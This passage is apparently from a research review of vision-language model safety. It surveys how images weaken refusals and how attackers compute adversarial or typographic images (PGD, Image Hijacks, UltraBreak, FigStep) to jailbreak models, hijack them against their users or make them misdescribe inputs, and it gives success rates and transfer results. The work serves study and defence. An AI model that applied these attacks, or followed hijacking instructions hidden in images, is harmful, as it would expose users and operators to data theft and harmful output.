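Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) ran that comparison in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*. They used VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful typed questions that can be answered without the harmless images paired with them. Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the replies. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B were as follows.

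| Input | Unsafe replies (%) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 1.91 |
| Question with a caption | 5.52 |
| Question with a blank image | 56.87 |
| Question with the image obscured by noise | 57.21 |
| Question with the original image | 61.53 |
| Question with the original image, shift corrected | 3.15 |

The blank image raised the rate of unsafe replies almost as much as the real one. The harmful words were in plain text every time, so the model could easily read them, and the image's content made little difference. The effect was weaker on a second set of prompts that were already written as jailbreaks. LLaVA gave unsafe replies to 12.73 per cent of these without an image and 21.52 per cent with one.

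The last row of the table comes from an intervention. Let $h_o$ be the activation for the original input, $h_t$ for the question alone, and $h_c$ for the question with a meaningless image. The aim is to estimate what the activation would have been without the effect of merely having an image:

$$h^* = h_o + \alpha\,(h_t - h_c)$$

The factor $\alpha$ sets how much of the shift to undo. Unsafe replies fell from 61.53 to 3.15 per cent with a separate correction for each input, and to 5.41 per cent with one direction for the whole dataset. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, they fell from 31.80 to 0.79 per cent. The smaller model's score on a science test fell only from 68.03 to 66.14, so the correction left most of its performance on that test intact.

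This is the best causal evidence for the original shift account, because changing the activations changed the behaviour while the question and the weights stayed fixed. However, it doesn't show which part of the shift suppresses refusal. Results on VLSafe also don't show what happens when the pictures themselves are harmful.

### The same content as a picture and as text

In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) collected 20,531 harmful images in seven categories, including guns, knives, alcohol and bloody scenes, and generated a caption for each. They asked three models to describe the toxic content, once from the image and once from the caption, and counted how often each model declined to produce a toxic reply.

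LLaVA-1.6 refused 51.94 per cent of the gun captions but only 1.95 per cent of the gun images. The language model it was built on refused 52.46 per cent of the captions, so visual training had left its text safety almost intact. This is further evidence against forgetting as the main cause. Qwen-VL-Chat refused far more text than the other two models, up to 88.73 per cent for knives, but no more than 5.72 per cent of the images in any category.

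The danger is smaller than these numbers suggest, because refusing to describe a photograph of a cigarette protects nobody, and a blind user may want the description. The experiment does show that the models were inconsistent, since they treated much the same content very differently depending on the type of input.

Xu and colleagues also tried to find where in the model refusal happens. They looked for the layer at which words of apology first gain more probability than any other words, then blocked the model's attention to the toxic words, five layers at a time. Refusals of text dropped most when they blocked attention in the layers they had identified. When they added a caption's average activation to the activations of the matching image, refusals of images rose, and they rose most when the activation was added in those same layers.

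Both steps are causal tests, but the second has a weakness because adding the activations of a caption the model already refuses may trigger a refusal without changing how the model interprets the picture. In a follow-up that partly addresses this, the group trained a model to bring image activations closer to caption activations, with no examples of refusing harmful images, and its refusal rate for gun pictures reached 30.83 per cent. The system also retrieves a related text for each image, but it was still safer than LLaVA-1.5 without the retrieved text.

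In 2025, Zou and colleagues isolated the part of the shift that runs along $s$. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, classifiers trained on text activations distinguished safe from unsafe text with about 90 per cent accuracy. When requests included images, the classifiers labelled about 95 per cent of safe requests and 70 per cent of unsafe ones as safe, much as in the sketch. The shift also aligned more closely with $s$ for requests the model did not refuse (a cosine above 0.7) than for those it refused (below 0.2). This comparison is correlational, because it compares requests already sorted by outcome.

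In these models, images shifted the activations and also made safe and unsafe requests harder to tell apart. Classifiers trained and tested on image inputs reached only about 65 per cent accuracy. If every image had caused the same shift, safe and unsafe requests would have stayed as far apart as before, and a new boundary would have separated them well.

To test the effect of the component along $s$, Zou and colleagues removed it:

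$$\hat{x} = x_{\text{image}} - \frac{(x_{\text{image}} - x_{\text{caption}})\cdot s}{\lVert s\rVert^2}\,s$$

The method cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate from 69.3 to 39.7 per cent for harmful words rendered as images, so position along $s$ influences refusal. But taking the dot product of both sides with $s$ gives $\hat{x}\cdot s = x_{\text{caption}}\cdot s$, which means the method replaces the image's component along $s$ with the caption's. The experiment therefore shows that refusal recovers when this component comes from text, but not that the image's own activation contained a usable signal of harm.

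### Newer models

LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, and several open models released since behave differently. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Developers built six of them by attaching a vision encoder to an existing language model, and describe the other four as natively multimodal.

The test combined different kinds of request with different kinds of image. One request was openly harmful. Another was neutral and asked for the steps of the activity shown in the image, so any harm could come only from the image, either as a picture or as written words. The table gives the percentage of requests refused, as judged by GPT-4o.

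| Model | Harmful request, no image | Harmful request, harmful picture | Neutral request, harmful picture | Neutral request, harm written in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 76.9 | 62.1 | 78.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.5 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 96.8 | 88.7 | 97.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B (native) | 94.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 | 99.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (native) | 99.6 | 98.1 | 93.4 | 100.0 |
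| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking (native) | 98.5 | 97.5 | 50.8 | 93.9 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking (native) | 79.2 | 67.8 | 10.4 | 61.7 |

The collapse in refusals that Liu and colleagues saw in LLaVA is mostly gone. Attaching a harmful picture to a harmful request lowered the refusal rate by more than ten points in only two of the ten models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GLM-4.1V. In Qwen3-VL-2B, which is not in the table, adding any image, even a blank one, raised the refusal rate.

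All ten models still refused less often when they had to recognise the harm in a scene than when they could read it. Part of this gap may arise because a written sentence can state an intention that a picture of an object does not show. Native training is not the deciding factor, since the gap is under 7 points in Qwen3.5-9B and over 40 in that model's reasoning variant.

Li and colleagues then searched for the individual neurons behind refusal. They first used a classifier to narrow about a million candidates to around two thousand. They replaced each leading candidate's activation with its average over safe requests and measured whether this reduced the likelihood of refusal more than doing the same to randomly chosen control neurons. They silenced the neurons that passed this test and repeated the search twice, because other neurons can compensate for silenced ones.

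They found between 48 and 130 such neurons per model using harmful text, but only between 0 and 9 using harmful images and the same procedure. Silencing the text neurons reduced refusals of openly harmful requests by 43 points on average. It also reduced refusals by 20 points when only the picture was harmful, so these models refuse pictures partly through neurons they also use for text. Silencing the visual neurons had no consistent effect on new images.

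This evidence is causal and covers far more models than the earlier work, but it doesn't show that visual safety is absent. Gemma-4-31B refused over 90 per cent of the harmful images used in the search, but none of its visual neurons passed the test, which suggests that its visual refusals depend on many neurons with small effects. GLM-4.1V also had none, but it refused too few of the images for the search to find much. In some models, silencing the text neurons mainly removed stock refusal phrases and left more of the decision to refuse in place. Models reliably refuse the 472 harmful intentions behind the table when they are written as text, so the table's rates are weak evidence about borderline requests.

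The direction of the shift may have changed too. Zou and colleagues had found a shift towards safety, but D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, found that activations for both safe and unsafe images pointed towards refusal in Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL 3.5 8B, most strongly in Gemma 3. In the sketch, a shift towards refusal would be (−3, 5), which puts both requests on the unsafe side. When D'Incà and colleagues subtracted the average activation for images of random colours, safe and unsafe images separated much better. The newer models' activations therefore do differ between safe and unsafe images, but a large offset common to all images obscures the difference.

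The two results are hard to compare because Zou and colleagues measured each image against a caption of it, while D'Incà and colleagues measured the raw activation. Still, these models routinely answer ordinary questions about pictures, so an activation that points towards refusal can't be enough to make them refuse. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) reports that in the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, the refusal signal was strongest for harmful text and only moderate for harmful images. This is a correlation, but it fits the refusal rates in the table.

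Experiments on activations need a model's weights, so outsiders cannot repeat them on the leading closed models. Xu and colleagues left out GPT-4V for this reason. The companies behind such models can also train on harmful images directly and add separate filters. LLaVA's 61.53 per cent therefore doesn't tell us how a current commercial assistant behaves, and the change from LLaVA to Qwen3.5 shows how much training can change such a figure. Greater reliance on text is more likely to extend to frontier systems, since Li and colleagues found it across six model families, but that is an extrapolation.

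### When neither the picture nor the question is harmful

Even if a model treated images exactly as it treats text, it could still miss dangers that appear only when the two are combined. For example, a user might upload a photograph looking down from a rooftop and ask for encouragement to explore a new world. The photograph and the request are each harmless alone, but together they suggest that the user may be thinking of suicide, and a cheerful answer could be disastrous.

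A filter that checks each input separately cannot catch a danger that arises only from combining an image with text. Let $r(v)$ be the risk it assigns to the image, $r(x)$ the risk it assigns to the text, and $\theta$ the threshold at which it intervenes. Both scores can be below $\theta$ while the risk of the combination, $r(v, x)$, is well above it. The model has to infer the danger from the two inputs together, because neither reveals it alone.

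*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced SIUO, a benchmark for such cases. It has 167 cases written by people and 102 made with AI assistance, across nine areas including self-harm, crime, privacy and religion. Good cases are hard to produce. GPT-4o generated 1,019 questions from 2,000 images, but only 102 passed an automatic check and human review. Commercial safety filters rated about 95 per cent of the benchmark's inputs as safe, as the design requires.

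Human judges assessed 15 models on the 167 human-written cases. GPT-4V gave safe replies most often, in about 53 per cent of cases, while the median for the other models was 23.65 per cent. The judges also recorded whether each reply was useful, since a bare refusal is a poor answer to someone in distress. GPT-4V often refused without offering advice. Gemini 1.5 and LLaVA-34B gave fewer safe replies but did better on safety and usefulness combined.

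The benchmark paper attributes failures to three missing abilities: integrating the image with the text, knowing the relevant facts or norms, and reasoning about what the user might do next. It labels each case by the abilities it needs and compares scores. This evidence is correlational, and the paper acknowledges that some labels are ambiguous.

More recent scores exist only for small models. *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) reports safe replies in 26.3 per cent of SIUO cases for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 13.2 per cent for LLaVA-1.5-7B, as judged by a vision-language model. Comparable results for the flagship models of late 2026 do not appear to be public, and GPT-4V is too old to represent them.

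Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on 1,400 examples that did not overlap with SIUO, which raised their scores to 69.5 and 73.7 per cent. A dataset this small is unlikely to have taught the models much about rooftops or medicines. They could probably already draw many of the necessary inferences but had not learned to act on them.

In a further experiment, Lee and colleagues used standard methods to find directions in the fine-tuned Qwen model's activations that separated harmful combinations from harmless ones almost perfectly. Yet when they removed those directions, the model either kept refusing or stopped producing coherent text. A signal that lets a researcher detect harm is therefore not necessarily the one that makes the model refuse. This may also be true of the signals that classifiers detect in the studies of image shifts.

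## Images altered pixel by pixel to change a model's behaviour

Even a blank picture weakened LLaVA's refusals, though it wasn't designed to. An attacker who can read a model's weights can do much better by calculating how to change each pixel to make a particular reply more likely. A small change to an input, computed to alter the model's output, is called an adversarial perturbation. Researchers have studied these perturbations since about 2013, at first in image classifiers, which assign a label to a picture. With a vision-language model, the attacker can aim for whole sentences instead of a label.

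### How attackers compute the change

Let $v$ be the original image, with each colour value scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let $x$ be the text that comes with it and $y^*$ the reply the attacker wants. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; L(v+\delta) = -\log p(y^* \mid v+\delta,\, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{for every colour value } i$$

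The loss $L$ is small when the model gives the chosen reply a high probability. The bound $\varepsilon$ limits how much any single colour value can change. A common choice is 8/255, or eight steps on the usual scale of 256 levels, a change most people would not notice in a photograph. Jain and colleagues also list bounds on the combined size of all the changes and on the number of values changed. The latter suits an attacker who controls only a small part of the picture.

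Most attackers solve the problem with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one step many times:

$$v_{t+1} = \Pi\big(v_t - \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_v L(v_t))\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_v L$ shows, for each colour value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value moves by the same small amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction lowers the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls back any value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from where it started or outside the range 0 to 1. With $\varepsilon$ at 8/255, a value that starts at 0.500 stays between 0.469 and 0.531, however many steps the attacker takes.

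Some attackers don't need to limit how much they change each pixel. A clerk trying to jailbreak the assistant can upload an image that looks like television static, but a supplier who wants the clerk to upload a doctored invoice has to make it look like an invoice.

### Why many tiny changes add up

A simplified model shows how changes this small can have a large effect. Suppose the model's tendency to comply were a weighted sum of the colour values, $s = \sum_i w_i v_i$. A 336 by 336 image has 338,688 values, and suppose every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. Moving one value by 8/255 changes the score by only 0.00003. But the attacker can raise every value that has a positive weight and lower every value that has a negative one, so that all the changes push the score the same way:

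$$\sum_i |w_i|\,\varepsilon = 338{,}688 \times 0.001 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 10.6$$

If the score is the natural logarithm of the odds of complying, adding 10.6 multiplies those odds by about 40,000. A model that complied once in a thousand tries would then comply about 98 per cent of the time.

Random noise of the same size would have almost no effect, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. The typical shift is $\sqrt{338{,}688} \times 0.001 \times 8/255$, or about 0.02. This is why a model can handle a grainy photograph but fail on a perturbation that looks much fainter.

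Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made a version of this argument about image classifiers in 2015. A real network often behaves roughly like a weighted sum when the changes to the image are very small, although its sensitivity varies from pixel to pixel. Its response is not exactly linear, so PGD recalculates the gradient at every step.

### Why words are harder to search

An attacker can also compute gradients for text, but they are much harder to use. The gradient might show that moving the vector for "invoice" slightly in some direction would reduce the loss. No token has that slightly different vector, so the attacker has to replace the whole token, and the gradient predicts the effect of such a large change poorly.

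GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a text attack from July 2023, uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, then runs the model on many candidates to find the best. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) compared the computation needed for text and image attacks. Their GCG attack changed 20 tokens and tried 512 candidates at each step. Their image attack changed an image represented by 1,024 tokens, using one forward and one backward pass per step. Both needed about 100 steps, and they estimated that the text attack took about 2.7 times as much computation.

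### The white-box experiments of 2023

In mid-2023 several groups tried PGD on the first open vision-language models. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) first tested text attacks, using two existing methods to search for up to 30 tokens that would make Vicuna output toxic phrases. The better method succeeded at most 8 per cent of the time.

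The attacks on Vicuna could have failed because the model was robust or because the attacks were weak. To find out which, the researchers built test cases on GPT-2, an older model, using only cases where a brute-force search had already found a working input. The better attack solved only 11.1 per cent of them, and 30.6 per cent when it could use ten times as many tokens, so its failure on Vicuna was poor evidence that Vicuna was safe.

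Images altered with up to 500 steps of PGD made LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4 produce the chosen toxic phrases in 100 per cent of cases. LLaVA needed about a third as much distortion as MiniGPT-4 and about a fifth as much as LLaMA Adapter, although all three have similar designs. The scoring program only checked whether the reply contained the chosen phrase, so the result shows that the attacker controlled the output but is weaker evidence that the models would give competent help with a crime.

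Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would also break text-only models. GCG, published the following month, found text strings that jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. Image attacks therefore worked better than text attacks at first partly because the text attacks were immature.

Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, showed that an attacker does not need a new image for each request. They took 66 derogatory sentences and ran PGD for 5,000 steps to find one image that made all of them more probable:

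$$\min_{v}\; \sum_{i=1}^{66} -\log p(y_i \mid v)$$

The formula contains no harmful request. The researchers then paired the finished image with 40 harmful instructions, sampled ten replies to each from MiniGPT-4, and checked the replies by hand. The table gives the percentage of replies that complied.

| Input added to the request | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
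|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| Altered image, ε = 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Altered image, ε = 32/255 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 |
| Altered image, ε = 64/255 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 |
| Image with no bound | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |
| Computed text, no bound | 58.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 |

The 66 sentences contained no instructions for violent crime, yet compliance with such requests rose by 30 percentage points at the smallest bound. Qi and colleagues compare the image to a tuned prompt, which can shift a model's behaviour in general without changing its weights. The computed text was less effective than the image in almost every comparison, despite taking about 12 times as much computation. Qi and colleagues warn that better text methods might narrow the gap. MiniGPT-4 was also easy to attack, since it already complied with half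 of the requests about violence and crime when the image was ordinary.

Both of these papers concentrate on getting harmful text out of a model. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, treated the image as a way to control the model more generally, including against its own user. They wrote the desired behaviour as a function $B$ that gives the output the attacker wants for any user message $c$, and looked for one image that works across a large set $C$ of messages:

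$$\min_{v}\; \sum_{c \in C} L\big(M(v, c),\, B(c)\big)$$

Here $M$ is the model and $L$ measures how far its output is from the desired one. The researchers trained most of their images on messages from a set of 52,000 ordinary instructions and tested them on 1,000 others. The model was a version of LLaVA built on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model, which had more thorough safety training than Vicuna.

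"Image Hijacks: Adversarial Images can Control Generative Models at Runtime" tests images designed to make a model do one of four things: print a fixed sentence with a link, copy the user's message into a command that emails it to the attacker, comply with harmful requests, or repeat a false claim. Each type of attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. The fixed-sentence attack reached 100 per cent in some tests, counting only exact matches, but failed under the tightest limit on pixel changes. Some images confined the changes to a square patch, as an attacker might do by placing an advertisement in a screenshot that the assistant reads.

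The false fact, that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, needed a different method because it is hard to write thousands of correct examples of responses consistent with it. The researchers instead gave the model a written instruction stating the false fact, recorded the probabilities it assigned to each next token, and computed an image that reproduced those probabilities without the instruction. Such an image can act like a hidden prompt, although it contains no words that a person or a text filter could read.

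For the clerk, this is the most worrying of the 2023 results. A supplier could in principle send an invoice file that looks normal but makes the assistant forward the clerk's message. This attack would be harder if the clerk photographed a paper invoice, because the camera, lighting and angle would change the pixels the supplier had computed.

### Models that turn pictures into codes

The 2023 attacks use gradients, so they need the model's reply to vary smoothly with the pixels. Chameleon's does not, because its tokenizer replaces each image vector with the closest entry in a fixed list of codes. A slight change to a pixel usually leaves the closest code the same, so the reply does not change and the gradient is zero. A slightly larger change can switch the code, but the attacker cannot predict this from the gradient.

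Rando and colleagues got round the problem by training a small network, which they called a tokenizer shortcut, to imitate the tokenizer with a smooth function. They then used the shortcut to compute gradients. One version produces vectors that go straight into the language model, and the other produces probabilities over the codes. They computed a separate image for each of 80 harmful requests and measured the percentage of attacks that succeeded with the shortcut and with the ordinary tokenizer.

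| Version of the shortcut | Shortcut in place | Ordinary tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors | 70.0 | 0.0 |
| Probabilities over codes | 71.3 | 47.5 |

Without any attack, the rate was 2.5 per cent. The more relevant figure for images is 47.5 per cent, because Chameleon has no shortcut in normal use. GCG, a text attack, did better, reaching 63.8 per cent on the same requests without needing a shortcut. Rando and colleagues conclude that images outperform text because they compare GCG with a higher image rate that depends on the shortcut. The abstract's figure of 72.5 per cent, for a single image used across many requests, comes from the vector version, whose images all failed with the ordinary tokenizer in the test above. Discrete codes therefore made the attack harder and less reliable but did not prevent it.

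### Do jailbreak images work on other models?

An attacker can't compute gradients on a closed commercial model, so the practical threat to such models depends on transfer, meaning whether an image computed on one model also works on another. Qi and colleagues found some transfer among three open models. An image computed on MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic text continuations from 34.2 to 57.5 per cent in InstructBLIP, which uses the same language model, and from 9.2 to 17.9 per cent in LLaVA. For each pair of models, they reported the strongest result from four perturbation sizes. It is also easier to make a model produce toxic text than useful answers to harmful requests.

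In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested whether images that jailbreak one model also work on others, using more than 40 open models. Most were from the Prismatic family, whose developers had varied the encoder, the language model and the training data, so the researchers could check which shared parts helped an attack to transfer. They optimised each image to make answers that were both harmful and useful more probable across a set of requests, and the pixels could take any values. Claude 3 Opus scored the replies for being both harmful and helpful.

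Every image worked on the model it was built on, usually in fewer than 500 steps, and safety training in the language model made no clear difference to how long this took. However, the images transferred little or not at all to other models, even those with the same encoder or the same language model. The researchers then built single images using groups of eight models at once. These images worked on all eight models in their group but on none outside it.

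Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for conditions under which transfer would be easier, and found some exceptions among near-identical models:

| Relation between attacked model and target | Result on the target |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights, target trained on additional data | Score rose from about 15 to 40–60%, against 87.5% on the attacked model |
| Same model after two more passes through its training data | About 40%, against 30% without an attack |
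| Same starting weights, but the target's projector was trained separately first | No transfer |
| Eight close relatives attacked together | Near the maximum, except on the model whose projector was trained first |

The failure with the separately trained projector suggests that transfer depends heavily on how image vectors enter the language model. Two models with the same encoder and language model can still learn different mappings between them.

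Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that images may give attackers so much freedom that they can easily find pixel values that exploit the quirks of one model, or even of eight. Attacking eight models took no more steps than attacking one, which fits this explanation. There are far fewer possible short text attacks, so one that works may be more likely to rely on something that many models share.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) offers another explanation, based on where an attack acts. In its tests on image classifiers, changes to the pixels transferred to other classifiers, but changes made directly to a network's internal vectors transferred little or not at all. Different networks receive the same pixels but represent them differently. An image jailbreak changes pixels, but the language model receives the image as vectors, so the attack may depend on how one model represents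 images internally. The classifier tests support this only by analogy.

### A later claim of transfer

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, report much more success with a method called UltraBreak. They computed one image on a single open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and tested it on other models. The method constrains the image by shifting, rotating and resizing it at random at each step and by penalising sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. It also rewards any reply close in meaning to the target instead of requiring the exact words.

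The attack set no limit $\varepsilon$ on how much each pixel could change, so the result is a plainly visible pattern of 224 by 224 pixels. A user trying to jailbreak the model can upload it, but a supplier could hardly pass it off as an invoice. Each request also told the model to begin its reply with a set phrase, which can weaken refusals by itself. The paper includes a test without the image, so the two effects can be separated. The table gives success rates on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, as judged by a classifier built for HarmBench, a standard test of jailbreaks.

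| Target model | Plain request (%) | Added wording, no image (%) | Added wording and image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.92 | 10.38 | 71.92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.00 | 0.38 | 35.77 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 2.12 | 2.12 | 30.00 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral) | 21.35 | 91.15 | 92.88 |

The image made almost no difference to LLaVA-1.6, where the wording alone was enough. It added between 28 and 62 points in the other three models, so its effect did transfer to them. The replies still scored low on StrongREJECT, which rates how specific and convincing a harmful reply is on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rose from 0.02 to 0.27 for Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.02 to 0.19 for GLM-4.1V.

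These results contradict the earlier study less sharply than the titles suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly left open the possibility of transfer attacks, and suggested that more constraints on the image might produce them. Cui and colleagues found that constraints did. When they removed the random changes and the smoothing, the image still worked on 63.27 per cent of requests to Qwen2-VL, but its success on Qwen2.5-VL fell from 35.77 to 2.31 per cent. The constrained images contained shapes that resembled letters. The researchers think these transfer well because vision-language models all learn to recognise text and patterns. If so, the successful images are more like pictures that a model can read than like invisible noise.

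The attack transferred less well to commercial models. On a milder set of requests, the success rate rose for three small, inexpensive models, from 26 to 38.78 per cent for GPT-4.1-nano, from 28 to 42 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6 to 16 per cent for Claude 3 Haiku. For GPT-5 it rose only from 24 to 26 per cent, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it fell from 30 to 20. The percentages appear to come from about 50 requests, in which case the rise for GPT-5 is a single reply.

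Cui and colleagues attribute the weak results to the difference in size between Qwen2-VL-7B and the leading models. In their other experiments, transfer generally improved when the attacked model was larger or the target smaller. But the leading models also had different safety training, and their providers may run separate filters, so the experiment can't show that size was the reason. Both leading models date from 2025, so the result is only indirect evidence about their successors.

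### Images that a model misdescribes

Attackers can also alter an image so that a model misrecognises what is in it, which Cui and colleagues distinguish from jailbreaking. One paper they cite, by Zhaoyi Li and colleagues (2025), claims in its title a success rate above 90 per cent against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. That is far higher than any rate in the UltraBreak tests on commercial models, but the tests measure different things, because making a model mistake a dog for a cat does not require overcoming its safety training.

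Misdescription is likely to transfer between models more easily than attacks that defeat refusals. To cause misdescription, the attacker only has to change what the encoder represents, and encoders trained on similar captioned pictures tend to learn similar features. The language model can then work normally and still describe the wrong subject. To defeat a refusal, the attacker has to make the language model behave in a way that its training discourages, and this may depend on details of that particular model.

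*Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 54 teams altered pictures from six car-mounted cameras to make models answer questions about the traffic wrongly. In the second phase, half of the score was based on answers from Dolphins, a model whose identity the organisers kept hidden. Teams earned more points the further each answer was from the correct one, and lost points for changing the pictures too much or adding long text to the questions.

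The winning team averaged 76.63 across the two models. Neither model's score could exceed 100, so the team must have scored at least 53 on Dolphins, the hidden model. However, it used blur and visible characters. The third-place team, which relied on gradients, averaged 71.19, which implies at least 42 on Dolphins. Some of these points may come from questions that Dolphins would have got wrong anyway, because the formula compares each answer with the correct one, not with the model's answer to the unaltered pictures. The results of Zhang and colleagues therefore support the claim that wrong answers transfer between models, but don't measure exactly how much.

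A misread invoice could cost the clerk's employer as much as a jailbreak. But to redirect a payment, an attacker must make the assistant report one particular account number, which takes much finer control than making a model give any wrong answer about a street scene.

### Who is exposed

Organisations that run an open-weight model unchanged are the most exposed, because anyone can download the same weights and compute an image against that exact model. The main danger is to users who process other people's files, since a supplier, for example, can't edit the model on a customer's server but can send the customer an image. Someone who wants forbidden text from a model on their own computer has easier options than computing an image. On Chameleon, for example, Rando and colleagues succeeded with 81.3 per cent of requests by removing the refusal direction from the model's activations, a higher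 rate than any of their images achieved.

Further training of an open model may give some accidental protection. In experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, two more passes through the training data removed most of the attack's effect. This protection isn't reliable, though, because an attacker could train several variants of the same open model and attack them together, the approach that came closest to full success.

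Sharing an encoder was not enough to make jailbreak images transfer between models, so knowing which public encoder a closed system uses may not help an attacker defeat its refusals. It could help much more in making the system misdescribe images, because the attacker can compute how to shift the encoder's vectors without access to the language model. The company can reduce that risk by using an encoder trained on perturbed images.

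The results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that fully closed services are the least vulnerable to jailbreak images computed on other models. Their smaller and cheaper models look more vulnerable, and images that make a model misdescribe what it sees are a more plausible threat to all of them. This protection could also weaken as attackers gain access to larger open models. A company would weaken it further by releasing an open model closely related to its closed one, since Schaeffer and colleagues found the strongest transfer between very similar models.

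## Harmful requests made through pictures or speech, compared with the same requests in text

A user who wants a forbidden answer does not need to compute pixels. Anyone can put a readable request into a picture, or say it aloud, without access to the model's weights. Many such requests succeed, but that alone does not make pictures and speech weaker than text, because the same trick might work just as well when typed. The comparison needs two attack success rates (ASR):

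$$\Delta = \text{ASR}_{\text{picture or speech}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{text}}$$

Both rates have to be measured with the same model, requests, judge and number of tries. A positive $\Delta$ means the added input is weaker than text.

Researchers have tested three broad classes of harmful request: written words shown as an image, meaning implied by a scene, and speech. These requests succeeded more often than the same requests in text in some comparisons and less often in others, depending on the model, the type of disguise and sometimes the number of tries.

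### From FigStep to newer models

In late 2023, Gong and colleagues introduced FigStep, an attack that writes the harmful request in an image and leaves only a harmless instruction in the typed text. In *Beyond Text*, Kumar, Jena and colleagues (2025) report a success rate against GPT-4V of 36 per cent for FigStep and 70 per cent for a variant that got past the model's text detector.

In 2024 Xin Liu and colleagues built MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark that covers 13 kinds of harm. It has four versions of each request: text alone, text with a generated picture of the subject, text with an image of the key phrase in writing, and text with both. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) adds a version that shows the entire request as writing in an image. Across models from the Qwen, InternVL and LLaVA families, this version's success rate was on average 11.60 percentage points higher than that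 of the typed request alone. It was only 4.97 points higher than that of the typed request with a generated picture, so adding the picture must have raised the success rate by about 6.6 points.

Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, ran a similar comparison on five models, two of them commercial. They submitted each of 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT as text alone, as text with an unrelated photograph, and through several published image attacks. One attack used a composite image, a grid of small pictures with the request written in some of them. The table shows the percentage of replies that an automatic judge counted as successful.

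| Model | Typed alone | With an unrelated photo | FigStep | Composite image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0 | 28.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1 | 32 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.3 | 0.0 | 13 | 29 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.7 | 4.8 | 29 | 60 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 8.6 | 10.9 | 73 | 84 |

The unrelated photograph made almost no difference. The rate fell slightly in four models and rose in GLM-4.1V by about seven requests out of 313. In LLaVA-1.5, however, even a blank image weakened refusals.

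*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) also compares the same typed requests with and without a picture that is harmless by itself. The requests were harder to refuse because they included an instruction not to decline. Across eight models, 31 per cent of requests succeeded with the picture and 35 per cent without it. The difference was two percentage points or less in four models. GPT-4o complied with 9 per cent of requests with the picture and 30 per cent without it, while Qwen VL Plus complied with 47 per cent with the picture and 31 per cent without it.

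FigStep no longer works on some leading models. It never succeeded against GPT-4o, whose replies all scored 0.011 or lower on a scale where 0.5 counts as success. But it still works on others. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* re-tested the attack with other requests and judges, and a single attempt succeeded in 3 per cent of cases on GPT-5.2, 33 per cent on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37 per cent on Qwen3-VL-235B. The rate was only 11.3 per cent on the smaller Qwen3-VL-32B, so a larger model is not necessarily safer.

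GPT-4o's rate rose from 1.3 to 28.4 per cent when the same underlying requests were made through the composite image. However, the attack also changed the wording around the request, and Chen and colleagues did not test a typed version with a comparable disguise, so the image may account for only part of the 27-point rise.

### Which part of an image makes the difference

Earlier papers had offered rival explanations for why image attacks work, including clutter that distracts the model and scenes that fit the request. Chen and colleagues tested these by changing the images while keeping the harmful request the same. They measured how many separate regions each image had, how dense its visual information was, whether its pictures were photographs or generated, and how closely it related to the request.

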